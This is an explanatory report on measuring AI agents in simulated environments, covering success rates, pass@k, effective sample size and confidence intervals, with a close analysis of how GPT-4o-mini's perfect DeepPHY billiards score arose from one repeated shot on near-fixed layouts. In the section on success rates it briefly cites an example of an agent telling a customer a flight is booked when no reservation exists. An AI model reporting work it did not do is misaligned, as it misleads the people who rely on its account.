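# When one repeated strategy earns a high benchmark score: deterministic models in fixed test environments

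## How success is measured when an AI agent acts in a simulated environment

An interactive benchmark is a test in which an AI model has to act rather than answer questions. The model sees the state of a simulated world, such as a video game or a billiards table, picks an action, sees what changed, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps. Researchers usually report the share of attempts that reached the goal. If the model gives nearly the same output each time and the test always starts the same way, a simple strategy that happens to work once will work on every run. The score will then be high, but the hundredth success adds almost no evidence beyond the first. The clearest example is the billiards task on which GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, scored 100%. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls this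 result misleading.

Explaining what went wrong there takes some vocabulary, and a small shooting game supplies most of it.

### One episode of a shooting game

*MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) rebuilds five Atari games on a ten-by-ten grid. Its version of Space Invaders starts with a cannon at the bottom and a cluster of aliens above it. At each step, the player receives an observation that shows which cells hold each kind of object and which way the aliens are moving. The player then picks one of six actions: move in one of four directions, shoot, or do nothing.

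When the player fires, the bullet starts moving upward, the aliens shift sideways, an alien bullet may come down, and the player sees a new grid. When an alien touches the edge of the screen, the whole cluster drops and reverses direction. Each alien the player hits disappears and earns a point, and the last few aliens speed up. The grid never shows the full state of the game, since it omits details such as the exact timing of the aliens' next move.

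The game ends when an alien or a bullet hits the cannon. The player can never win it, because clearing a wave brings a faster one. A test of success or failure therefore needs an added goal and time limit, such as clearing the first wave within 300 steps. The attempt fails if the cannon is hit or the steps run out first.

A language model can play this kind of game through text. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on Aliens, a similar shooting game, and on five other games. At every step, the software writes a prompt containing a map made of keyboard characters, the rules in plain English, the available actions and the player's position. The model replies with an action, the game carries it out, and the software writes the next prompt. The standard prompt contains no past moves, so the model chooses each action using only the current prompt.

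The *agent* is the model, which observes the game and chooses actions. The *environment* is the game, including its starting state and the rules for how it changes. An *episode* is one run from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit. A *layout* is the arrangement at the start of an episode, such as the positions of the aliens and walls. Layouts can change while the rules stay the same. For example, the version of Space Invaders in *JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of Atari games, has an option that moves all the player's shields to new horizontal positions without changing the aim of the game.

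A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to a probability for each available action. This definition includes rules that ignore the history altogether, which are important later in this report.

The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Success is judged by the final state of the environment, not by what the agent says. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the game Aliens, Li, Lin and colleagues ran each model five times on each of five layouts, for a total of 25 episodes. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's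 Gemini-3-flash each won 20 episodes (80%), while GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-405b each won two (8%). Both of the Llama model's wins came on the same layout, which the overall rate does not show.

### Where chance enters

Run the same agent on the same layout twice and the results may differ. There are two places to look for the cause.

The model is one source of variation between runs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. If a model in the shooting game gives "fire" a probability of 70%, it will fire in about seven runs out of ten at a temperature of 1, and almost every time at a temperature near zero.

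A model is *deterministic* if the same input always gives the same result, and setting its temperature to zero does not fully achieve this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. At temperature zero, one agent built on the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. The causes they list include rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process many requests together. Small differences then grow over the thousands of tokens in a coding session, because everything an agent writes becomes part of its next input. They have much less room to grow when a model replies with just one of six moves, so "deterministic" is probably a better approximation there.

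Chance can also enter through the environment, either at the start of an episode or throughout it. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) distinguish these two cases in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a study of how researchers test agents on Atari games. A game may pick its starting state at random but involve no chance after that, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same end. Chance may also act throughout the episode, as in Young and Tian's version of Seaquest, a submarine game in which enemies keep emerging from random places at the side of the screen until the episode ends.

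Putting model and environment together gives four combinations.

| | Fixed environment | Random environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed model** | Every run is the same. A repeat can expose a fault in the set-up and little else. | Runs differ because the situations differ. Repeats show how one unchanging policy copes with them. |
| **Random model** | Runs differ because the model's choices differ. Repeats show how often those choices succeed in this one situation. | Runs differ for both reasons. Repeats give an average, but one failure alone does not reveal its cause. |

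In many tests, chance affects both the environment and the model's choices. *General Video Game AI* (2018), which describes the framework that runs Aliens, calls its games "(generally) stochastic". In the trials where the models also saw their earlier moves, Li, Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0.9, which adds randomness to a model's output. The problem of a repeated strategy arises when both the model and the environment are deterministic, or nearly so.

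### Four ways to clear the same wave

Now suppose an agent clears the first wave in every episode. Policies of very different quality could have done it.

The simplest strategy is a *constant policy*, which picks the same action at every step whatever it observes. In the shooting game, that could mean standing still and firing. This can work because the aliens move from side to side in a block. If the block carries each column over the cannon's line of fire, and no alien bullet lands on the cannon's cell, the cannon can hit aliens in every column without moving.

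An agent can also play a whole game from a memorised sequence of actions, such as left twice, fire, wait, fire, right, and so on, regardless of what is on the screen. Machado and colleagues call policies like this *open-loop*, and a constant policy is the simplest kind. A good sequence works every time in a fixed environment, but in a random environment an alien will eventually appear somewhere the sequence does not account for.

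The remaining two are *closed-loop*, meaning that the actions depend on what the agent observes. A *heuristic* is a simple rule of action that often works without modelling consequences, such as "move under the nearest alien and fire". An agent with this rule can follow the aliens around, but it cannot detect that a bullet is about to land in the cell under the nearest alien.

Planning means working out the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one. A planner would see the bullet coming and wait a step. It might also shoot the outermost column first instead of the nearest alien, because the block drops only when an alien touches the edge, so a narrower block takes longer to come down.

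On a single fixed layout, all four policies could score 100%, so the success rate would not distinguish them. The record of moves would not either, because a deterministic heuristic makes the same moves on every run, and replaying a recording of those moves produces an identical record. The policies differ in how they would respond to changes in the environment, which a fixed test does not include.

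The results for Aliens have a milder version of this problem. Li, Lin and colleagues also tested three conventional game-playing programs that search through possible future moves. All three won 100% of their Aliens games, which were too easy to show the difference between them. On Boulderdash, a harder game in which a player who digs in the wrong order can be trapped by boulders, they won 56%, 28% and 4%. A success rate can also understate an agent's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reads the transcripts of its agents' runs as well as counting passes, partly because a bug in the test can make a capable agent fail.

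### Several attempts at one task

Many benchmarks let an agent try more than once, and two measures with confusingly similar names describe the result.

*Success within K attempts* is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at most K tries. DeepPHY (Xu and colleagues) calls this measure "Pass@K". Every attempt at a task starts from the same view, but from the second attempt on, the agent also receives the record of its earlier failures. Later attempts therefore depend on earlier ones, and even a deterministic model may change its move because its input has changed. If the agent succeeds on the seventh try, it may have learned from the first six, or it may just have been trying one option after another.

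*pass@k*, with a small k, comes from tests of computer programming. It is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so, as in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024),

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that wins one game in five has a pass@5 of about 67%.

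In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the observed success rate in its place gives a biased answer. They instead take a larger number of runs, n, count the successes, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 comes to 78%, where the shortcut gives 67%. For a whole benchmark, the score is the average over its tasks.

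Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, a stricter measure than the probability that at least one does. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three runs and a more than 98% chance of succeeding in at least one.

These measures assume that each run is an independent draw from the model's possible outputs, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out. Extra runs help only to the extent that they differ. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one try and 0.8 with a hundred, because the higher setting gave more varied programs. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average single-run success rate of 34.4%. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If both the model and the environment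 are fully deterministic, and the agent has no record of earlier failures, every run of a task gives the same result. All three rates are then equal, and pass@100 is the same as pass@1.

### From a score to a claim about skill

When a model wins 80% of its games of Aliens on five layouts, readers usually infer that it can play games of this sort and would do about as well on similar layouts it was not tested on. Hardly any of them care about those five layouts in particular.

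*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, evaluators often report a single figure without making clear which one they mean. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for the choice of questions as well as the variation between runs. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without enough evidence to conclude that they differ on similar questions in general.

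An average score also doesn't show whether results vary between test items or between repeated attempts at the same item. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models scored roughly 83%. On one set, word problems about small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other set, about whether logical arguments are valid, scores differed less between questions, but repeated answers to the same question varied more. In a game, the layouts correspond to the questions. An agent can average 80% by winning every time on four layouts out of five and never on the fifth, or by winning four times out of five on each layout. More runs on the same five layouts would soon distinguish the two cases. How the agent would do on a sixth layout depends on how much the five have in common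 with it, and on whether the agent's policy responds to the aliens' positions.

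## The billiards task on which GPT-4o-mini scored 100%

DeepPHY tests whether models that take both images and text can act sensibly in worlds that follow physical laws. Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, assembled it from six existing simulators and games. In PHYRE, the model places a ball to set off the right collisions. In I-PHYRE, it removes blocks at chosen moments so that balls fall into a pit, and in Kinetix, it controls motors and thrusters. Two more are the phone games Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. The sixth is billiards, which runs on Pooltool, an open-source simulator by Evan Kiefl.

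The benchmark's results cover 16 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and a "mock" player that picks actions at random. Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 and report averages over three runs. They tried two prompts. The plain one requires only an action, while the other also requires the model to predict what its action will do. Scores below are for the plain prompt unless otherwise noted.

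### The rules of the task

Nine-ball pool has a white cue ball and nine numbered balls. On each shot the player must first hit the lowest-numbered ball on the table, but potting the 9-ball wins the game, even if another ball knocks it in. In Xu and colleagues' version, the model plays alone and succeeds if it pots the 9-ball within 15 shots. Each model plays 100 games.

Before every shot, the model receives a picture of the table from above and chooses a speed and a strike point from a menu. The speed can be low, medium or high, which the software translates into 2, 5 or 8 metres per second. (The *Hello World* tutorial for pooltool, the simulator, describes 8 as a large speed.) The cue tip can strike the white ball in the centre or at one of eight points around it. Striking high makes the white ball run on after a collision, striking low draws it back, and striking to one side makes it curve.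 Three speeds and nine strike points give 27 possible shots.

The software aims every shot for the model by pointing the cue straight at the lowest-numbered ball, and it ignores the height of the cue. Xu and colleagues made these simplifications because models do badly at choosing exact angles. The simplifications also remove much of what makes pool difficult, since a human player has to decide where on the target ball to hit, and a small error sends that ball wide of the pocket.

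DeepPHY calls each billiards shot an "attempt", which is confusing because in puzzles like PHYRE a new attempt restarts from the original scene. In billiards, each shot starts from where the last one left the balls. According to the prompt, balls potted earlier stay off the table, and the white ball comes back if the model pots it. The results also support this reading, because GPT-4o-mini won by repeating one shot that had failed several times. In a deterministic simulator, the same shot from the same position would have failed every time, so the balls' positions must have changed between shots.

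### The scores

GPT-4o-mini won every game. The next best model, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, won three quarters of them, and random actions won almost half. This table shows the percentage of games that selected players had won by a given shot.

| Player | Shot 1 | Shot 3 | Shot 6 | Shot 9 | Shot 12 | Shot 15 | Average shots in games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.50 |
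| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0 | 0 | 42 | 52.5 | 54 | 75 | 7.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 28.5 | 69 | 69.5 | 70 | 72.5 | 3.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Random actions | 2.33 | 10 | 18.33 | 31.33 | 40 | 48 | 7.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 34.5 | 9.86 |
| o3 | 0 | 4.67 | 10 | 13 | 19.67 | 25.67 | 8.64 |

Two human players, both co-authors of the paper and neither an expert, also won 100% of their games, in 12.34 shots on average. Xu and colleagues offer these human results only as a rough estimate.

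By average shot count, both GPT-4o-mini and random play, at 7.88 shots, look more efficient than a person. The average covers only the games a player won, so it leaves out the 52% of games that random play failed to win within 15 shots. A low average can mean that a player pots the 9-ball quickly, or that it either wins early by luck or doesn't win at all.

The rest of the ranking is also odd. Eight of the 16 models did worse than random actions. GPT-4o, which is larger than GPT-4o-mini, won about a third of its games. OpenAI's o3 ranked first on both PHYRE and I-PHYRE but third from bottom on billiards. If the billiards task measured a general grasp of physics, one would expect o3 to rank near the top and GPT-4o-mini to rank much lower.

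GPT-4o-mini's results in the other five environments make its perfect billiards score even more surprising. On Angry Birds it passed eight of 34 levels (23.53%), while random actions passed six (17.65%), and both collected 14 stars. On Cut the Rope it passed seven of 88 levels (7.95%), while random actions passed ten (11.36%). It also scored below random actions on I-PHYRE (45% to 62.5%) and on Kinetix, and a couple of points above them on PHYRE. A model could in principle be good at billiards alone, because these games call for different skills, above all timing in Cut the Rope, but the other results give no reason to expect it.

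### How Xu and colleagues explain the perfect score

Xu and colleagues don't believe the score either, and they explain it partly by how the models play in general. They describe a "brute-force heuristic" in which models shoot at maximum power and send the target ball along the most direct path into a pocket. They write that this works on simple layouts but neglects cue-ball control, the skill of leaving the white ball where the next shot will be easy. They also found that no model planned with the game's finer physics. For example, models rarely used side spin to change an angle, or top and bottom spin to set up the next shot.

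The paper calls GPT-4o-mini's 100% score "misleading" and "a product of deterministic output and a non-random environment". The model found a shot that happened to work and kept repeating it.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a second model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, also won 100% of its games under the prompt that asks for a prediction. They put a cross beside both models' results under both prompts, and contrast these with the results of the other successful models, which changed their shots during a game.

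The paper's opening picture lists the best model score in each environment. For billiards it gives 72.5%, which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini makes sense if its score is an artefact, but Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 75% and has no cross beside it, so 72.5% isn't the best remaining score. This may be a slip. The conference version, which Xu and colleagues published in the proceedings of AAAI (a large AI conference) in March 2026, has the same figure in the same picture. Its main results table is shorter and has no row for GPT-4o-mini, although the discussion still cites that table for the model's high success rate. The best model score for billiards in that table is 68%.

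### Power, spin and aim

The details in the appendix don't fit the general description very well. GPT-4o-mini chose medium speed and top spin on every shot. Medium speed was 5 metres per second and the maximum was 8, so the model with the perfect score was not using maximum power, whatever the other models did. It did use spin, but not for any purpose, since it chose the same spin wherever the balls lay.

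The software also partly determines the "most direct path". Every player, including the one that picks at random, shoots straight at the lowest-numbered ball because it cannot choose another direction. A model can control how hard the white ball hits and how it moves afterwards. It's fair to say that the models showed no cue-ball control, but the task offers few ways to use it and little reason to. If a player leaves the white ball in a bad spot, the software still aims the next shot automatically, and the 9-ball counts even if it goes in after a lucky collision.

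The random player wins 48% of games within 15 shots, so luck alone often pockets the 9-ball. If every shot had the same chance of winning, that chance would be a little over 4%, because fifteen failures in a row would then happen 52% of the time.

### Deterministic output and a constant policy

Xu and colleagues attribute the repeated shot to the temperature. They write that at 0.1, GPT-4o-mini's output "became deterministic", and so it produced the same action every time. This conflates deterministic output with repeating one action, since a deterministic model can still act differently when its input changes.

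A deterministic model gives the same answer to the same picture, but its answer can change when the picture does, and here the picture changed after every shot. Over a game, GPT-4o-mini was shown seven or eight different ball layouts and chose medium speed and top spin for all of them. Low temperature alone can't explain this, because most of the other models in the comparison varied their shots at the same setting. GPT-4o-mini followed a constant policy, and the low temperature kept deviations from it rare.

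With a fixed model and a fixed starting table, repeated runs would add no evidence to the 100% score, even if the model had carefully planned a different shot for every picture. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini wasn't reasoning about the table comes from the record of its choices.

The prompt may have encouraged the model to repeat itself. In PHYRE, the text that follows a failed try includes an instruction, in capital letters, not to repeat an earlier action. The billiards prompt shows the current table and requests the best speed and strike point. It has no instruction against repetition and no list of what the model has already tried, so it does little to discourage a model from repeating its usual answer.

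When the prompt asked for a prediction, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 100% to 50%, with all of its wins coming on the second shot, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rose from 50% to 100%. It's more likely that the new wording led each model to a different fixed shot, which happened to work better or worse, than that the same request halved one model's understanding of billiards and doubled the other's.

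### How many different games were there?

If the environment was "non-random", all 100 games should have begun with the balls in the same positions. Xu and colleagues don't describe how they set up the starting positions, and the simulator, pooltool, doesn't guarantee identical ones. According to its documentation, only the 1-ball and the 9-ball have fixed places in a standard nine-ball rack. The software assigns the other balls to the remaining places at random and leaves small random gaps between neighbouring balls. To get the same rack twice, a programmer has to set a seed (a number that fixes the random choices) or reuse a saved table.

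The published scores suggest that the games began from the same table layout, or from very few layouts. Random actions won 2.33% of games on the first shot, or seven games in 300. If every game had started from a newly shuffled rack, the models should have had some lucky first shots too. With the same 2.33% chance per game, a model would go through 100 games without a first-shot win only about one time in eleven. Yet 30 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt had no first-shot wins. The two exceptions were Gemini-2.5-Pro, which won 36.5% of its games on the first shot, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which won 23.5%. Both rates are very high for an opening shot in pool. They make more sense if the starting layouts were repeated and one or two of the 27 shots happened to sink the 9-ball at once. Random play would occasionally pick such a shot, and a model that tended to choose it would often win on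 the first shot.

The environment looks close to fixed, as Xu and colleagues say, but it probably wasn't completely fixed. They write that GPT-4o-mini succeeded on its eighth shot in every trial, which would make its average 8.00, but they report 7.50. The table shows no wins by shot 6 and 100% by shot 9, so every win came on shot 7, 8 or 9, and the average can only be 7.50 if at least half of the games ended on shot 7. A model that always makes the same shot, on one table, in a deterministic simulator, would also win all of its games or none of them, so a completely fixed environment doesn't explain the two scores of 50%.

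These results would make sense if most models had two runs and each run used its own starting table. Most of the percentages in the billiards results are whole or half numbers, which is what two runs of 100 games would produce. Three runs would tend to produce thirds, and thirds do appear for random actions and for o3. GPT-4o-mini could have won on the seventh shot throughout one run and on the eighth throughout the other, which averages 7.50. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could have won every game of one run on its second shot and lost every game of the other. This reconstruction relies on rounded figures and may be wrong in its details, but there must have been some variation of this kind to produce these numbers.

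On this reading, GPT-4o-mini's perfect score comes from winning about two distinct games, which wouldn't be surprising. Suppose a fixed shot does about as well as random shots, and so has a 48% chance of sinking the 9-ball within 15 shots on any given table. Over two tables, a model that never changes its shot would have a 23% chance of scoring 100%, a 50% chance of scoring 50%, and a 27% chance of scoring zero. The four results that Xu and colleagues marked with a cross are two scores of 100% and two of 50%. The assumption behind the calculation is crude, since some shots are surely better than others, but models could get these results with some luck and no knowledge of billiards.

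The crosses may also mark too few models. Random actions gain wins fairly steadily as the shots go by, but several of the unmarked models gain theirs in jumps. Gemini-2.0-Flash had won nothing by shot 3 and 42% of its games by shot 6, and then went from 54% to 75% over the last three shots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won 69% by shot 6 and gained almost nothing after that. A model that varied its play a little but kept following the same few sequences of shots from the same table would produce jumps like these. Xu and colleagues credit these models with adjusting their strategy. They may be right, but the scores alone can't show it, and I-PHYRE's 40 separate puzzles are a better test of that sort of ability than 100 games from nearly the same start.

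### The rerun that would settle it

Xu and colleagues have good reasons for their explanation of the 100%. They directly observed that GPT-4o-mini always chose the same shot, and the near-fixed starting position fits the numbers. But they did not rerun the task with random layouts in either version of the paper, so they did not test the claim that the score depended on that position and that GPT-4o-mini would have done much worse with other layouts.

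A model that played only medium speed with top spin might still win 70% or 80% of games from shuffled racks, since that could be a decent all-purpose shot when the software does the aiming. The main problem would then be a task so forgiving that repeating one kind of shot is enough. If the rate fell to around the 48% of random play, the main problem would be the fixed start. Shuffling the racks would solve only the second. DeepPHY has no baseline that plays a single shot throughout, which would have helped to distinguish the two problems. Anyone with the simulator could run the experiment without a language model, by playing medium speed and top spin from a few thousand random racks.

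### Later work on the task

The models in the original comparison are now old, and later researchers have used the billiards task to test new methods. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) introduces a method that turns the raw output of a physics simulator into labelled events, such as a bounce or a collision, for language models to reason about. Memery and Subr tested it on three of DeepPHY's environments, including billiards, and learned a separate set of event detectors for each one. They found that language models reasoned better about a simulation when given the labelled events. A language model can also use the events to turn a goal stated in plain English into a scoring program, and a conventional optimiser then searches for the action that scores best. Because the optimiser finds the shot in that setup, a win at billiards is not evidence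 that the language model could have chosen it.

Xu, Bu and colleagues, who created DeepPHY, returned to the task in *ICPRL* (2026). They trained one model to improve its choices in light of earlier failures and another to predict whether a proposed action will succeed. A search procedure uses these predictions to pick the action, which is planning in the sense of the previous section. Billiards was not among the training environments. The combined system won 71% of games, which they describe as more than double the performance of strong baselines such as o3. They cite results like this as evidence that the system actually learns the physics of an unfamiliar environment.

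For billiards, that comparison makes the new system's score look stronger than it is, because o3 won only 25.67% of games in the original results, far fewer than the 48% won by random actions. The new system's 71% is a real improvement over random play, but Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored slightly higher without any special training, and a model that ignored the table had scored 100%. The new system may well plan its shots, and its results in the other environments may show that. But a planner can score lower than a constant policy on this task, so the billiards score is poor evidence for or against planning.

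*BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026) uses program-generated layouts and has the model predict what will happen from a single image instead of playing shots. Failures include trouble with sequences of collisions and a "stasis bias", which looks like another form of the same habit, a default answer that depends too little on the image. Such an answer will often be wrong on varied tables, which lowers the score. But because the model makes only one prediction per table, it never has to deal with the consequences of its last shot, which DeepPHY was designed to test.

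## Why repeated runs of a deterministic model add little evidence

A deterministic agent on a fixed layout of the shooting game plays the same game every time, so after the first run we already know the results of the next 99. A score of 100 wins in 100 games could come from 100 different games or from one game repeated 100 times, so the total means little until we know how similar the runs were.

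### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* of a set of runs is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. If testers draw layouts at random from all those the game allows and run the model several times on each, the effective sample size depends on r, the correlation between runs on the same layout. This correlation is 0 if two runs on the same layout agree no more often than two runs on different layouts, and 1 if runs on the same layout always agree.

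The formula comes from asking how far the average of n runs on one layout is likely to stray from the agent's success rate over all layouts. Suppose each result has variance σ². The variance of the sum then has n terms of σ², one per run, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of runs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of n_eff independent runs would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

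n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0, n_eff is n. With r = 1, the denominator is also n, so n_eff is 1 however many runs there are. For values in between, n_eff levels off at 1/r as n grows. At r = 0.5, no number of runs provides more evidence than two independent ones. At r = 0.9, a hundred runs provide as much evidence as 1.11 independent runs, so repeats can add almost nothing even when a model isn't perfectly deterministic.

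Language models can be this repetitive even at an ordinary temperature. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. On the half of their data that had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten judgments therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Treating them as ten independent judgments would typically make the standard error almost three times too small. These were one-step judgments, so the figures may not apply to games.

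Researchers cannot estimate r, which the formula requires, from a benchmark with a single starting layout. A hundred wins on that layout could come from an agent that repeats one lucky success or from one that would win on almost any layout. If researchers know that both the model and the environment are deterministic, they do not need to estimate r, because every repeat must match the first run.

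### What a perfect score is worth

The usual standard error for a success rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends for agent benchmarks. This formula fails at a perfect score because p(1 − p) is then zero, so the margin of error is zero even after a single win.

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this by asking which true success rates could plausibly have produced the result. For a perfect score, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which the observed 100% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors too high:

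1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for p gives n/(n + 3.84).

| Independent successes, no failures | Lower end of the 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 96% |

By the Wilson interval, a perfect score on 100 independent runs supports a success rate of at least 96%, but if the runs are copies of one run, that lower bound falls to 21%. Even 21% is too high, because the interval relies on an approximation that is poor for a single trial. An exact calculation gives 2.5%, since an agent with a 2.5% success rate would still win its only game 2.5% of the time. For 100 independent successes, the two methods agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

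The published figures suggest that GPT-4o-mini's perfect billiards score came from about two distinct games. If so, the lower end of the score's confidence interval is 34%, below the 48% that random actions achieved.

This doesn't count against deterministic models themselves. If a deterministic agent plays one game on each of 100 randomly drawn layouts and wins them all, the 96% figure is justified. The games are independent because the layouts are drawn at random, so the agent's own choices don't need to vary.

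### When high correlation counts as a virtue

Mustahsan and colleagues also use the correlation between runs, and for them a high value is good news. They ran search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools. They then split the variance of the results into a part between questions, σ_b², because some questions are harder, and a part between runs on the same question, σ_w². The *intraclass correlation* is the first part's share of the total:

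r = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

They rate a correlation of 0.75 or above as good reliability and one below 0.5 as poor. On GAIA's hardest questions, a search agent based on GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with a correlation of 0.30, and one based on GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with a correlation of 0.63. They take the higher correlation as a sign that the accuracy gain is real and not the result of a lucky sample.

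A high correlation r is useful to a company that wants an agent to handle the same request the same way each time, but for a researcher who wants to know how the agent does on new requests, it means that most of the repeats were wasted. A deterministic agent that succeeds on some questions and fails on others has an r of 1, whether it solves 90% of them or 5%. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if r also rises, but r can rise merely because the agent has become more rigid.

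A low intraclass correlation is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the runs are noisy or that the configurations barely differ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this measure to separate real differences between agent configurations from noise between runs. Telling the configurations apart takes far more runs on its astronomy questions than on its other tasks, because nearly all the astronomy runs use the same weak specialist model and there is hardly any difference to find.

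Where Mustahsan and colleagues are most useful here is on how to spend a fixed budget. With m layouts and k runs on each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk).

Adding layouts shrinks both terms, but adding runs per layout shrinks only the second. In the paper's example of 400 runs, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. For a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, σ_w² is zero, so the number of runs per layout, k, has no effect on the standard error. The best plan is therefore to run as many layouts as possible once each, and the worst is to repeat a single layout.

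### How temperature narrows the output

A low temperature can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. The model gives each candidate for the next token a score. The program divides the scores by the temperature, takes the exponential of each result, and scales these values to add up to one. If two options differ in score by d, the odds in favour of the higher one at temperature T are therefore exp(d/T) to 1.

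Suppose a model has two possible actions, each a single token, with scores that differ by 0.5.

| Temperature | Odds for the favourite | Chance of choosing it once | Chance of choosing it 15 times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.90 |

With the same scores, the model almost never makes the same choice 15 times in a row at a temperature of 1, but it usually does at 0.1, the setting in DeepPHY.

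At a low temperature, a model can choose the same shot every time without strongly preferring it. GPT-4o-mini averaged 7.5 shots per game over 100 billiards games, or about 750 in all. Over that many shots at a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 0.5 between the favourite and the other action would lead to about five departures from the favourite, while a gap of 0.9 would most likely lead to none. Yet at a temperature of 1, a model with a gap of 0.9 would choose the other action nearly three times in ten.

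The real case is more complicated because there were 27 possible shots and each answer took several tokens. The calculation also assumes that the same shot was the most likely choice for every picture of the table.

### Evidence that models settle on one course

The DeepPHY results for PHYRE, the ball-placing puzzles, show the effect across 1,000 tasks. Xu and colleagues report pass@1 to pass@5 and define K as the number of attempts, but the figures don't fit that definition. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a pass@1 of 8.2%. That is its success rate after ten attempts at each puzzle, whereas after one attempt it had solved only 1.9%. The other players' figures line up in roughly the same way. K almost certainly counts whole runs of ten attempts each, so pass@5 is the share of puzzles that a model solved in at least one of five runs. (Elsewhere Xu and colleagues mention only three runs.)

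On that reading, we can estimate r. If two runs have the same success rate p, the share of puzzles solved in both is 2 × pass@1 − pass@2. Subtracting p² from that share and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the correlation r. The last two columns below are rough estimates made this way from the published figures.

| Player | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | Estimated r | Five runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
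| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| o3 | 22.5% | 28.1% | 33.5% | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Random actions | 7.8% | 13.6% | 22.7% | 0.19 | 2.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved the same 82 puzzles on every run. Within a run, its score rose from 1.9% to 8.2% as the prompt gave it its past failures and an instruction to try something new, so it was not following a constant policy. The simplest explanation is that it made the same series of attempts on every run. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gained nothing from repeated runs on I-PHYRE, where it solved 20% of the puzzles over one run and 20% over three. Random actions solved 57.5% over one run and 82.5% over three.

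Random actions gain the most from repeated runs because each run tries something new. Some puzzles are much easier than others, though, and random runs tend to solve the easy ones again. The gain is therefore smaller than it would be if every puzzle were equally hard, when a 7.8% chance per run would compound to about 33% over five. The ranking depends heavily on the number of runs. On PHYRE, 13 of the 16 models beat random actions over one run, but only three do over five.

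A flat line means that further attempts solved none of the 918 puzzles the model missed the first time. It doesn't by itself mean a lack of skill, since someone who understood the other 82 would also solve the same 82 every time.

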